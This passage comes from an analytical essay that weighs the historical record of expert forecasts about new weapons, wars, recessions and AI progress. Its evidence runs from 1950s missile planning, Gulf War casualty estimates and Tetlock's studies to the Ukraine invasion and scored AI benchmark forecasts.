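The hydrogen bomb made long-range missiles useful even if they were inaccurate. A bomb 500 times as powerful destroys buildings about eight times as far away, by the cube-root rule, and by 1954 such bombs were becoming light enough for a rocket to carry. That year a committee under John von Neumann advised the Air Force to build an intercontinental missile and to accept misses of two or three miles. America's Atlas and the Soviet R-7 both first flew in 1957, and by the late 1960s such missiles were the main way both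 countries planned to deliver nuclear weapons.

Whether twelve years counts as "many" is debatable, and Gainor thinks weak early warheads and hard engineering explain America's slow start better than prejudice does. But besides doubting the date, Bush told the defense secretary in 1948, as head of the military's research board, that long-range missiles would be a waste.

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, judged this better than Bush did. In November 1945 he warned of missiles like the V-2 with atomic warheads. The aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán had reported to him in August that engineers could build a rocket to cross an ocean, though von Kármán expected it to have wings. After budget cuts, the Air Force kept paying for winged missiles and dropped the wingless kind. Of the winged missiles, the Navaho never entered service and the Snark stayed in service for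 two years.

### Casualties in the Gulf War

Before the American-led coalition attacked Iraqi forces in January 1991, military analysts estimated how many casualties American forces would suffer. Joshua Epstein of Brookings calculated 3,000 to 16,000, including at least 1,000 dead. The Center for Defense Information, founded by retired officers, expected 45,000 casualties and 10,000 dead. Saddam Hussein seems to have thought along similar lines, since he had told the American ambassador in July 1990 that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle.

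Fewer than 150 Americans died in combat, so even Epstein's lower figure was about seven times too high. These were forecasts of how the war would be conducted, and they missed a large change.

Stephen Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) disputed the common view that technology explained the result of the 1991 Gulf War. Biddle agreed that the coalition's losses were unusually low, at about one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in 1967. But Marines in tanks of 1960s design had also lost very few people, and many Iraqi units had survived the bombing and fought back. Biddle also ran computer simulations of one tank battle, 73 Easting, changing one factor at a time. American losses rose sharply if the Americans lost some of their technology, and also if the Iraqis dug their positions properly and posted sentries who gave warning. He concluded that mistakes lead to far heavier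 losses against new weapons than against old ones, and that Iraq made a great many.

If Biddle is right, Aschenbrenner's favourite example is a poor guide to what a 20-year lead would do against a skilled army. But simulations of one battle are limited evidence. Real armies also always make some mistakes, so a weapon that makes every mistake fatal would still be a very large change.

After the war, some officers expected technology to do much more. Admiral William Owens, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff until 1996, predicted that sensors would soon let an American commander see almost everything important in an area 200 miles on each side. In Iraq after 2003, insurgents with rifles and home-made bombs killed thousands of Americans who could not tell them from civilians.

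### Cyber war

Richard Clarke, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, described a knockout blow by computer in *Cyber War* (2010), written with Robert Knake, in which hackers cause blackouts, refinery fires and train crashes across America within fifteen minutes. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned in 2012 of a possible "cyber Pearl Harbor". Thomas Rid, a security specialist like Clarke and Panetta, argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* that hackers would spy, sabotage and subvert but would hardly ever use violence on the scale of a war.

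Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine are the best test so far. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. In 2017 malware aimed at Ukraine spread around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. About an hour before the invasion in February 2022, Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian military used. Many people had expected far worse, but Lennart Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk, two scholars of cyber conflict, had predicted that month that there would be no cyber "shock and awe". Maschmeyer's reason was that fast operations tend to have weak effects, while those with strong effects take months to prepare and may spread out of control.

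Russia used missiles and drones to cut Ukraine's power that autumn, and at one point about ten million people had no electricity, more than forty times as many as in the 2015 hack. Clarke's forecast therefore looks like a false alarm so far. But Ukraine had also moved government data abroad and had years of practice at repairs, so the warnings may have helped to prevent what they described. And human teams planned nearly all these cyberattacks, so we cannot tell from this record what AI systems might do.

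### The quick knockout

Lawrence Freedman, co-author of *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, reviews 150 years of such predictions in *The Future of War* (2017). He finds that writers keep expecting one side to win with a surprise first blow, and give much less thought to what happens if the victim keeps fighting. Many were also arguing for a policy, such as a bigger navy or disarmament, and predicting a sudden defeat supported their case.

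Bonnal's month, Conan Doyle's six weeks of submarine attacks, Douhet's bombers and Clarke's fifteen minutes all fit this pattern. But quick victories do happen, as when Germany beat France in six weeks in 1940. Some people expect superintelligence to give one state a decisive advantage. Freedman's history is a reason to ask them what the other state would do the next day, though it cannot rule out that this time the other state would do nothing.

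### Counting the cases

In the table below, S marks security specialists, T scientists, engineers and technology executives, and O everyone else. The last column is for people who correctly doubted that a weapon would bring a predicted change.

| Weapon | Foresaw a large change | Miss | False alarm | Correct doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles and trenches | Moltke (S), Bloch (O) | General staffs (S) | Bloch, on the end of great wars (O) | |
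| Submarines | Fisher (S), Conan Doyle (O) | Penrose Fitzgerald (S) | Fisher, on submersible battleships (S) | |
| Aircraft | Sims (S) | Phillips (S) | Douhet (S), Air Staff (S), London psychiatrists (O) | Ludlow-Hewitt (S) |
| Nuclear weapons | Bush and Conant (T), Brodie (S) | Rutherford (T), Leahy (S), Groves (S), Blackett (T) | World-government scientists (T) | Harmon committee (S) |
| Long-range missiles | Arnold (S), von Kármán (T) | Bush (T) | | |
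| Precision weapons | | Gulf casualty forecasters (S) | Owens (S) | |
| Cyber weapons | | | Clarke (S) | Rid (S), Maschmeyer and Kostyuk (S) |
| Drones | Hammes (S), Schmidt (T) | Calcara and colleagues (S) | Enthusiasts of 2020 (S) | |

The totals are:

| Type of forecaster | Foresaw a large change | Miss | False alarm | Correct doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security specialists | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
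| Technologists | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Others | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

When a large change came, the security specialists in the table had foreseen it in 6 of 13 cases and the technologists in 3 of 6, which is almost the same rate. The specialists' false alarms are also nearly as common as their misses, so the table provides no evidence that they tend to expect too little change.

Classifying or scoring a few people differently can change this result. Blackett was a physicist but also a former naval officer. If he counts as a security specialist, and Bush gets credit because "many years" turned out to be twelve, the specialists foresaw 6 changes out of 14 and the technologists 3 out of 4. If instead Groves, a military engineer who ran the bomb project, counts as a technologist, the specialists did better, with 6 out of 12 against 3 out of 7.

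Other entries are just as arguable. Conan Doyle was right about the method but wrong that eight submarines would be enough. Calcara's group was right about large drones. Schmidt made his forecast in 2023, when drones were already changing the war. Brodie's forecast counts as a success only as long as nuclear peace lasts. Only Brodie, Bloch (on the end of great wars) and the world-government scientists made forecasts about war itself, so the table contains very little evidence on the question that matters most.

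### Why the list gives no error rate

People remember these forecasts because the outcomes surprised someone, so it would be a mistake to conclude from them that security specialists miss about half of all large changes. Fisher's 1914 memorandum shows how such lists come about. To defend the submarine, he listed inventions that experts had mocked, including steam engines, iron ships, breech-loading guns, turbines, wireless and aircraft. All of them had succeeded, and he left out the mocked inventions that went on to fail.

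Suppose experts made 200 forecasts about new weapons, of which 150 were correct, 40 were false alarms and 10 missed a large change. Suppose also that historians remember 15 of the correct forecasts, 8 of the false alarms and 8 of the misses. Misses would then make up 26 percent of the remembered forecasts (8 of 31) but 5 percent of all forecasts (10 of 200). They would also seem as common as false alarms, although there were four times as many false alarms.

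Failed weapons are easy to forget even when they cost a great deal. Gainor traces one, the nuclear-powered aircraft, to the same studies in which von Kármán's group promoted long-range missiles. The United States spent about a billion dollars on it before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. Few people now cite it as a case of experts expecting too much. The last column of the table is nearly empty for a similar reason, since hardly anyone writes books about officers who correctly predicted that a new device would not matter.

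Experts also seldom agreed. A historian could argue that admirals underrated the submarine by quoting Penrose Fitzgerald, or praise them by quoting Fisher or Kennedy. A fair test would need a full list of who made forecasts at the time, drawn up by someone who did not know how the weapons turned out.

### When a miss costs far more

Someone worried about AI can accept all this and still say that counting errors is the wrong approach, because some errors do far more harm than others. Leahy's doubts about the atomic bomb delayed nothing. The general staffs' faith in attack helped to kill hundreds of thousands of men in a few months. If one miss could mean a nuclear war, a government should put up with many false alarms to avoid it.

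The argument is sound, and simple arithmetic shows how far it goes. Suppose that responding to a false alarm costs 1 unit, that ignoring a real danger costs 99, and that a response always works. A government should then respond whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds:

1 ÷ (1 + 99) = 1 percent

But this assumes that the response is safe. If a needless response has a one-in-ten chance of causing an equally bad disaster, its expected cost is 1 + 0.1 × 99, or 10.9 units, and the threshold becomes:

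10.9 ÷ (10.9 + 99) ≈ 10 percent

When evidence is weak, high stakes therefore justify cheap, safe precautions but not dangerous ones. After Fisher's memorandum, Britain could have studied convoys and stored more grain for very little money, and would have lost almost nothing if Germany had kept to the law. Bombing a rival's data centres because of a forecast is dangerous, because a false alarm could start the war that the forecaster feared.

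## Scored forecasts of political events

Since the 1980s, researchers have collected predictions before the events and counted all of them, including the dull ones, to avoid the bias of relying on the forecasts people remember. Their results bear on two criticisms of security specialists, that they too readily assume the future will resemble the past and that others forecast better.

### How a good score can hide a missed break

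Most of these studies use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecaster who gives a coup an 80 percent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Researchers also check calibration, which is whether events a forecaster calls 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time.

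Suppose a dictator survives for 59 months and falls in the sixtieth. Each month, three people estimate the chance that he will fall that month.

| Monthly forecast | Average score, first 59 months | Average score, all 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0164 |
| Always 10% | 0.0100 | 0.0233 |
| 1% for 54 months, then 30% | 0.0077 | 0.0158 |

The person who always gave the dictator a 1 percent chance of falling looks far better than the others until the last month. Even after the dictator falls, that person beats the one who always said 10 percent and nearly ties with the one who gave six months' useful warning. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that the Brier score penalizes overprediction and underprediction equally. They add that analysts who were wrong only once should not expect praise if their one mistake was about World War III.

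### Tetlock's experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades running the best-known study of expert forecasts, which he published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) reports that he recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and had collected 82,361 forecasts from them by 2003. They answered questions inside and outside their own fields. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*).

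Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with those produced by simple rules. One rule, which he called the chimp, gave every outcome the same chance. Others used base rates or assumed that the latest trend would continue. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did slightly better than the chimp and slightly worse than the rules that predicted more of the same. Experts also barely outperformed well-informed people from other fields.

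How the experts thought mattered more than their credentials or politics. Tetlock called one group hedgehogs, because they applied one big idea to everything and were often certain. The foxes drew on many ideas and said "however" a lot. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists scores on a scale where higher is better:

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Base rates from the recent past (broad version) | −0.045 |
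| Base rates from the recent past (narrow version) | −0.025 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Chimp | −0.010 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Extending each case's own trend (cautious version) | 0.035 |
| Formal statistical models | 0.070 |

These results count against the idea that experts go wrong by extrapolating. On average, Tetlock's experts would have done better to extrapolate more, because an expert who just extended each country's recent trend would have beaten even the average fox. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of the book, LeCompte says that hedgehogs predicted too much change.

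But base rates from the recent past did worse than the chimp, probably in part because the study covered the end of the Cold War, when some old frequencies stopped applying. The experts may deserve a little more credit than they got. Collins notes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the economist Bryan Caplan thought the test was too hard on them, because Tetlock mostly left out easy questions on which any expert would have beaten a chimp.

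### Forecasting tournaments

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, began a forecasting tournament among five teams. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), by Tetlock and colleagues, covers 743 of the volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Some forecasters were consistently better than others. The better ones tended to be intelligent, open-minded and knowledgeable about politics. Training in probability and working in a team also helped.

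Political knowledge therefore did help, even though most of the volunteers were not professional analysts. Tetlock and Mellers cite a newspaper report that the tournament's best methods were more accurate than the intelligence community's own forecasts. Such comparisons are hard to make fairly because intelligence reports seldom contain numbers, so somebody has to guess what probability the writers meant. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* examines a similar claim about a market in which intelligence staff bet on events, and finds that analysts' individual forecasts were about as accurate as the market's.

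The tournament is good evidence that some generalists can forecast well over periods of months. It is weaker evidence that they can forecast large breaks, because its 199 questions over two years could include only a few.

### Cautious analysts and overconfident officials

Canadian intelligence analysts forecast very accurately in one study. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that fifteen analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts put 94 percent of events on the right side of 50 percent. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who gave every event the average frequency. They were also underconfident, especially on hard and important questions, so Mandel and Barnes could improve the analysts' forecasts by making them more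 extreme, for example by changing 75 percent to 90 percent.

Security officials did much worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty countries, most of them students at advanced military colleges. When they said a statement had a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering "50 percent" to everything. They showed some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit.

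Both findings can be right because the tasks were different. The Canadians wrote about their own regions, discussed their judgements with colleagues and had to defend them to a manager. The officials answered thirty or forty survey questions on many subjects, mostly about present facts, and their careers did not depend on the answers. Friedman describes the officials' results as a measure of intuition. Their overconfidence can be reduced, since he also found that two minutes of reading about earlier groups' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274.

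The Canadians may also have had easier questions. Tetlock and Mellers note that 96 percent of the Canadian forecasts looked less than a year ahead, while many of Tetlock's looked five years ahead or more. More than half of the Canadian forecasts were almost perfect, which is hard to achieve on uncertain questions. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes found no support for the idea that easy topics mainly explained the good results. In one test, the reports' most important judgements were as accurate as the rest. But important questions can also be easy, such as whether two hostile countries will go to war in the next six months, because the answer is nearly always no.

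One of Friedman's experiments bears on whether specialists expect too little change. He asked half of a group of officials how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and the other half how likely it was that Islamic State had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions like this, they added up to 110 percent. The officials apparently found it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false. Friedman thinks this may help explain why foreign policy analysts tend to overrate the chance of change. It might also have inflated the share of strategists who told the Atlantic Council they expected a world war.

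### The Soviet collapse and the Arab uprisings

Good average scores mean little if specialists miss the few events that matter most. In the mid-1980s, few Western experts on the Soviet Union expected it to disappear within a decade. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik had asked in a 1969 essay whether the country would survive until 1984. He foresaw that its nationalities would break away, but he expected a war with China to cause the collapse between 1980 and 1985. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 without such a war.

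The CIA's Soviet analysts gave a better-timed warning. In April 1991 they reported that the country was in deep crisis and that hardliners might try to seize power. Hardliners attempted a coup that August, and the union broke up soon afterwards. But several republics had already declared independence by April, so the analysts were recognising a break-up that had already begun.

The Arab uprisings surprised specialists more completely. Gregory Gause, a scholar of the region, wrote in an essay summarised in Middle East Forum's *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring* that the vast majority of academic specialists were as surprised as everyone else. They knew that Arab governments were unpopular and faced serious economic problems. But many had concentrated on explaining why those governments lasted, and so underestimated the forces working against them. AI-focused analysts say something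 similar about security specialists.

Some scholars reject the charge. Good Authority's *Explaining the Arab Uprisings* says that protest, civil society and new media had long been a major part of the field. *Unrest in the Arab World* argues that the survival of Arab governments through several worldwide waves of democratisation was a real puzzle that deserved study. Hosni Mubarak ruled Egypt from October 1981 to February 2011. A specialist who predicted at the end of each year that he would last another year would have been right 29 times before being wrong. Theories of why autocracies last also kept some of their value, since none of the region's monarchies fell in 2011.

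Generalists did no better. Gardner and Tetlock found no hint of the uprisings in The Economist's forecasts for 2011, and knew of nobody else who had correctly predicted them. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that his analysts had often described the pressures in Tunisia and Egypt, but that these had existed for years or decades. Nobody could have known that one fruit seller's protest would set off the uprisings.

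A group of American complex-systems researchers came closest when they warned the US government in December 2010, four days before that protest, that high food prices could cause unrest and political instability. They had found a real source of danger but did not say which governments would fall.

Specialists do not seem to have solved the problem since. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, less than two weeks into a rebel offensive. Lynch (2024) wrote in *The Arab Uprisings Never Ended* that many had assumed it would stay in control of Syria. Until the offensive, its survival through more than a decade of civil war was a good reason to expect it to last.

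### Forecasts before the invasion of Ukraine

American and British intelligence agencies detected signs of a possible Russian attack on Ukraine in late 2021 and correctly warned in public that Russia was preparing to invade. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) treats the episode as a unique case of warning intelligence. It is one of the clearest successes among dated forecasts of a major war. American international relations scholars were less sure. In a poll that closed in late January 2022, just over half of them expected Russia to use more force against Ukraine within a year.

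The same agencies badly misjudged how the fighting would go. America's most senior general reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. *The Russia-Ukraine War* (Cohen and O'Brien, 2024) reviewed 181 reports and articles, mostly from think tanks or the major media. It found that analysts had widely expected Russia to surround or seize Kyiv within days and beat Ukraine's regular forces within weeks. Instead, Russia withdrew from around Kyiv after several weeks of fighting.

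Between 10 and 20 people dominated the public discussion. They counted Russia's new aircraft and missiles and pointed to its combat experience in Syria, but paid little attention to corruption, supply problems or morale. Major think tanks published fewer than five reports that looked at a possible war from Ukraine's side. Hew Strachan, a military historian, writes in the report's foreword that Russia's force of about 175,000 troops was too small for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres.

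This mistake was almost the opposite of the one AI-focused analysts describe, because the specialists greatly overestimated how much Russia's military modernisation had changed and expected a quick Russian victory. They also chose a poor reference class. The Economist suggested that Russia might reach Kyiv as easily as American forces had reached Baghdad in 2003.

Cohen and O'Brien blame the analysts' small, close-knit community. Most of its members had degrees in political science and careers in think tanks, knew Russia much better than Ukraine, and approvingly cited one another. In excerpts from the report reprinted by NIPP (2024), they also review the analysts' later excuses. Some said they had almost been right, because Russian troops nearly secured an airport outside Kyiv on the first day. Others said war is always unpredictable. Cohen and O'Brien reply that people who really believed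 this should have sounded less certain beforehand.

Their remedy is to bring in generalists. That might help, but the dissenters they mention already knew the subject well. Some were retired officers who had helped train Ukraine's army, and so knew more about it than the Russia analysts did. Several academic specialists had also urged caution about Russia's military reforms before 2022. One of them, Bettina Renz, later defended some of the analysts' work in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023), where she responds to critics who say that analysts had relied almost entirely on numbers and technology. Her verdict is more forgiving than Cohen and O'Brien's.

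Russia military analysts have also offered a political explanation. *Start with the Political* (War on the Rocks, 2022) acknowledges that many of them were shocked, and attributes Russia's bungled invasion to Moscow's false assumptions about Ukraine. The article warns against concluding that Russia's forces are weak in general. Russia's later recovery makes that warning sensible, but the forecasts of a quick victory were still wrong.

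### What economists did before 153 recessions

Revolutions and invasions are too rare and too different from one another to show how often experts miss a turning point. Recessions are more common, and economists publish growth forecasts every month. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) compared forecasts with results for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted 153 recessions, defined as years in which a country's output fell.

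| Average private forecast | Recessions forecast | Recessions missed | False alarms in 1,153 other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 148 | 8 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 35 | 33 |

In April of the year before, the average forecaster had predicted about 3 percent of the 153 recessions. Even in October of the recession year, the average forecast still showed growth in 35 cases.

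The economists' April forecasts were right about whether there would be a recession in 1,150 of the 1,306 years in the data. A person who never forecast a recession would have been right in 1,153, so by this measure the economists did slightly worse.

This measure is a little unfair, because a growth forecast isn't a probability. Suppose an economist sees an 80 percent chance of 3 percent growth and a 20 percent chance that output will shrink by 3 percent. The average is:

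0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1.8 percent

The published forecast would show healthy growth, even though the economist saw a serious risk of recession. Averaging many economists' forecasts can also hide one that predicted a recession. But this does not explain why so many forecasts were still wrong the following October.

The economists also missed booms, so they seem to have had trouble predicting change in either direction. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), an official body with different incentives from a bank's, missed 147 of the 153 recessions in its forecasts from the April before. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference. An and colleagues say their evidence gives some support to the view that forecasters lacked information more than they lacked the incentive to predict recessions.

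A wider count had a similar result. According to BNN Bloomberg (2019), the economist Andrew Brigden found that since 1988 the IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year they happened. He said the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

### New wars are harder to predict than continuing ones

Statistical models of conflict can look impressive because wars tend to continue. If 30 of 200 countries are at war, and the next year four of those wars end and three new ones begin, a model that predicts no change will be right about 193 countries, or 96.5 percent, but miss every new war.

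In 2010 the political scientists Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke tested two of the best-known models of how civil wars start. James Fearon, who doubts that AGI would make a disarming nuclear strike possible, built one of them with David Laitin. That model gave none of the 107 outbreaks in its data a chance above 50 percent. The other, by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, gave 3 of 46 outbreaks a chance above 50 percent, along with five cases where no war broke out.

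Fifty percent is a harsh standard, since a good forecast of a rare event should usually be well below it. A model can still be useful if it picks out the countries at greatest risk. Also in 2010, the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group, reported that its model could distinguish, two years ahead, countries heading for serious instability from stable ones about 80 percent of the time.

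But even that level of accuracy produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose 3 of 160 countries will have a new crisis, and the model correctly classifies 80 percent of both the troubled and the stable ones:

- Crises caught: 0.8 × 3 = 2.4
- False alarms: 0.2 × 157 = 31.4

Only about one warning in fourteen would be correct. A government could use the list to decide where to send more diplomats, but not to predict next year's wars.

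The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call the start of violence in a previously peaceful country the "hard problem" of conflict prediction. A recent war is by far the best clue that another is coming, and these countries have not had one. Mueller and Rauh found that newspaper articles help, because the topics journalists cover shift as tensions rise, but these outbreaks are still much harder to predict than renewed fighting. War between nuclear-armed great powers is even harder to predict, because there are no recent cases for a model to learn from.

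### Whether outsiders can time a break

Most of the misses seem to have happened because rare events are hard to predict. Bankers and IMF officials missed nearly the same recessions, and both journalists and professors missed the Arab uprisings. If expertise were the main cause, people without it should have predicted these events more often than experts did.

Expertise can still make the problem worse. Tetlock's hedgehogs did worse than chance because they trusted one theory too much, and the Russia analysts reinforced one another's confidence. Both groups' errors included predicting too much change, so telling specialists to expect more sudden changes would not fix them. Asking for probabilities, scoring the forecasts and listening to people who know the other side's army would probably help more.

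Outsiders have shown skill at forecasting, but not yet at timing breaks. Good Judgment's best volunteers beat most people on questions that resolved within months. Amalrik and the food-price researchers each saw a real danger, but Amalrik got the date and the cause wrong, and the researchers didn't name a government. Telling skill from luck in timing breaks would take a long record. If each country has a break once in fifty years, someone who follows ten countries for twenty years will see about four. Predicting two of them instead of one could easily be chance.

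AI-focused analysts have no comparable record of scored forecasts about revolutions or wars, so nobody can tell yet whether any of them predict such events well.

The best-timed warning of a major war in these cases came from intelligence officers, who had secret sources and could watch an army of 175,000 gather at a border. Governments might get similar notice of an invasion of Taiwan, which would require a large build-up of ships, fuel and troops. They could expect much less notice if a rival sabotaged an AI project, because a cyberattack on a data centre requires no such build-up.

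## Scored forecasts of technology and AI progress

Technology forecasts are easier to score than forecasts of war, because anyone can check whether a machine could do a predicted task by a given date. If AI-focused analysts forecast better than security specialists on any subject, it should be technology. Since 2022, the AI-focused analysts have forecast AI better than generalists, although most still expected too little progress. The published scores mostly compare them with superforecasters and the public, so any advantage over security specialists is an inference. Security specialists also have a respectable record on military technology, at least for the technologies they thought of.

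### Military technology in 2020

In the 1990s, several American writers predicted what weapons armies would have in 2020. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked 81 of their predictions about land warfare. These came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army study project, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer, so most of the forecasters were security specialists.

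Ten senior Army scientists graded the predictions. A prediction was entirely true if, in any country, the kind of system it described had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. Graders could also give partial credit, and most gave half a point to the prediction that a combat aircraft would have tilting rotors.

The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Predictions about sensors averaged 0.95, while those about weapons for hitting targets in direct view averaged 0.50. Overall, predictions about information technologies averaged 0.87 and those about physical technologies 0.65. Kott and Perconti point to a similar gap in 1967 forecasts for the year 2000. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, but fewer than half were right in other fields. One explanation is that computers were already improving and getting cheaper at a steady rate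 in 1967, so forecasters only had to extend the trend.

If the pattern holds, people should trust forecasts of AI software more than forecasts of the machines that AI is supposed to design. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on both kinds of forecast, because somebody has to build the mouse-sized drones and the thousands of interceptors per missile.

Three of the five sources predicted that swarms of loitering munitions would be able to destroy many ground targets. These predictions came more than twenty years before small drones became the deadliest weapon in Ukraine, so the idea was not new to security experts.

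The 0.76 needs careful interpretation because a prototype that had passed its tests earned as much credit as a weapon every army owned. Some predictions also contradicted each other. O'Hanlon expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles by 2020, while Peters and the magazine article expected an airborne laser that could destroy other aircraft, so at least one of these predictions was likely to earn credit. Kott and Perconti cite a stricter study of technology forecasts, which found only 14 percent of long-term forecasts successful. It allowed an error of up to 30 percent of the forecast period, so a 20-year forecast could be off by at most six years in either direction.

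The most serious limit is that Kott and Perconti counted only technologies that someone had predicted. A forecaster who names ten inventions and sees eight arrive scores 0.8, even if an eleventh that nobody mentioned decides the next war. The study therefore measures false alarms, not the misses that security specialists are accused of. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that failing to foresee a technology is just as serious as wrongly predicting one.

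### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, published a project in 2020 that looked for sudden jumps in technological progress. It traced several dozen measures of technology, some over centuries, and expressed each jump as the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. For example, if the power of the best explosive had been rising by one unit a year and a new explosive added fifty units at once, that would be a fifty-year jump.

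By this measure, the first nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per kilogram of explosive, but they brought no clear jump in energy per dollar. Ten events in the project clearly produced a jump of more than a century on at least one metric. These included the first intercontinental missile, but also a very large steamship and a suspension bridge, which had no comparable effect on the balance of power.

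The researchers chose many of the measures because someone had suggested they might contain a jump, so even a count of ten probably overstates how common jumps are. We can't infer from this count whether AI will cause one. AI could also transform military power without a jump if a steep trend continued for long enough.

### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and spent several months trying, mostly without success, to change one another's minds. The AI specialists gave a median 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38 percent. The superforecasters also thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely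 as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100.

The forecasts closed at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
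| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these results about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, but even the experts put each one below 50%.

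On the climate questions, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on AI, where this made them less wrong. A habit of expecting progress in one's own field could produce both results without any special insight.

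Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. In both groups, the typical forecaster did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Tetlock had found much the same in his earlier study of political experts. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

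The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of every long-term risk it examined. This evidence is limited because there were only 38 short-term questions and some groups were tiny. For example, only five AI specialists answered one of the questions about when AGI would arrive. Still, the tournament does not support the claim that the people who were right about AI tend to be those who fear it most.

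### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, scored more recent forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He concluded in October that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks someone would have done pretty well by expecting what these leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to eighteen months.

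| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
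| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more bullish than most forecasters on both of the tests in the table, so their misses were larger still.

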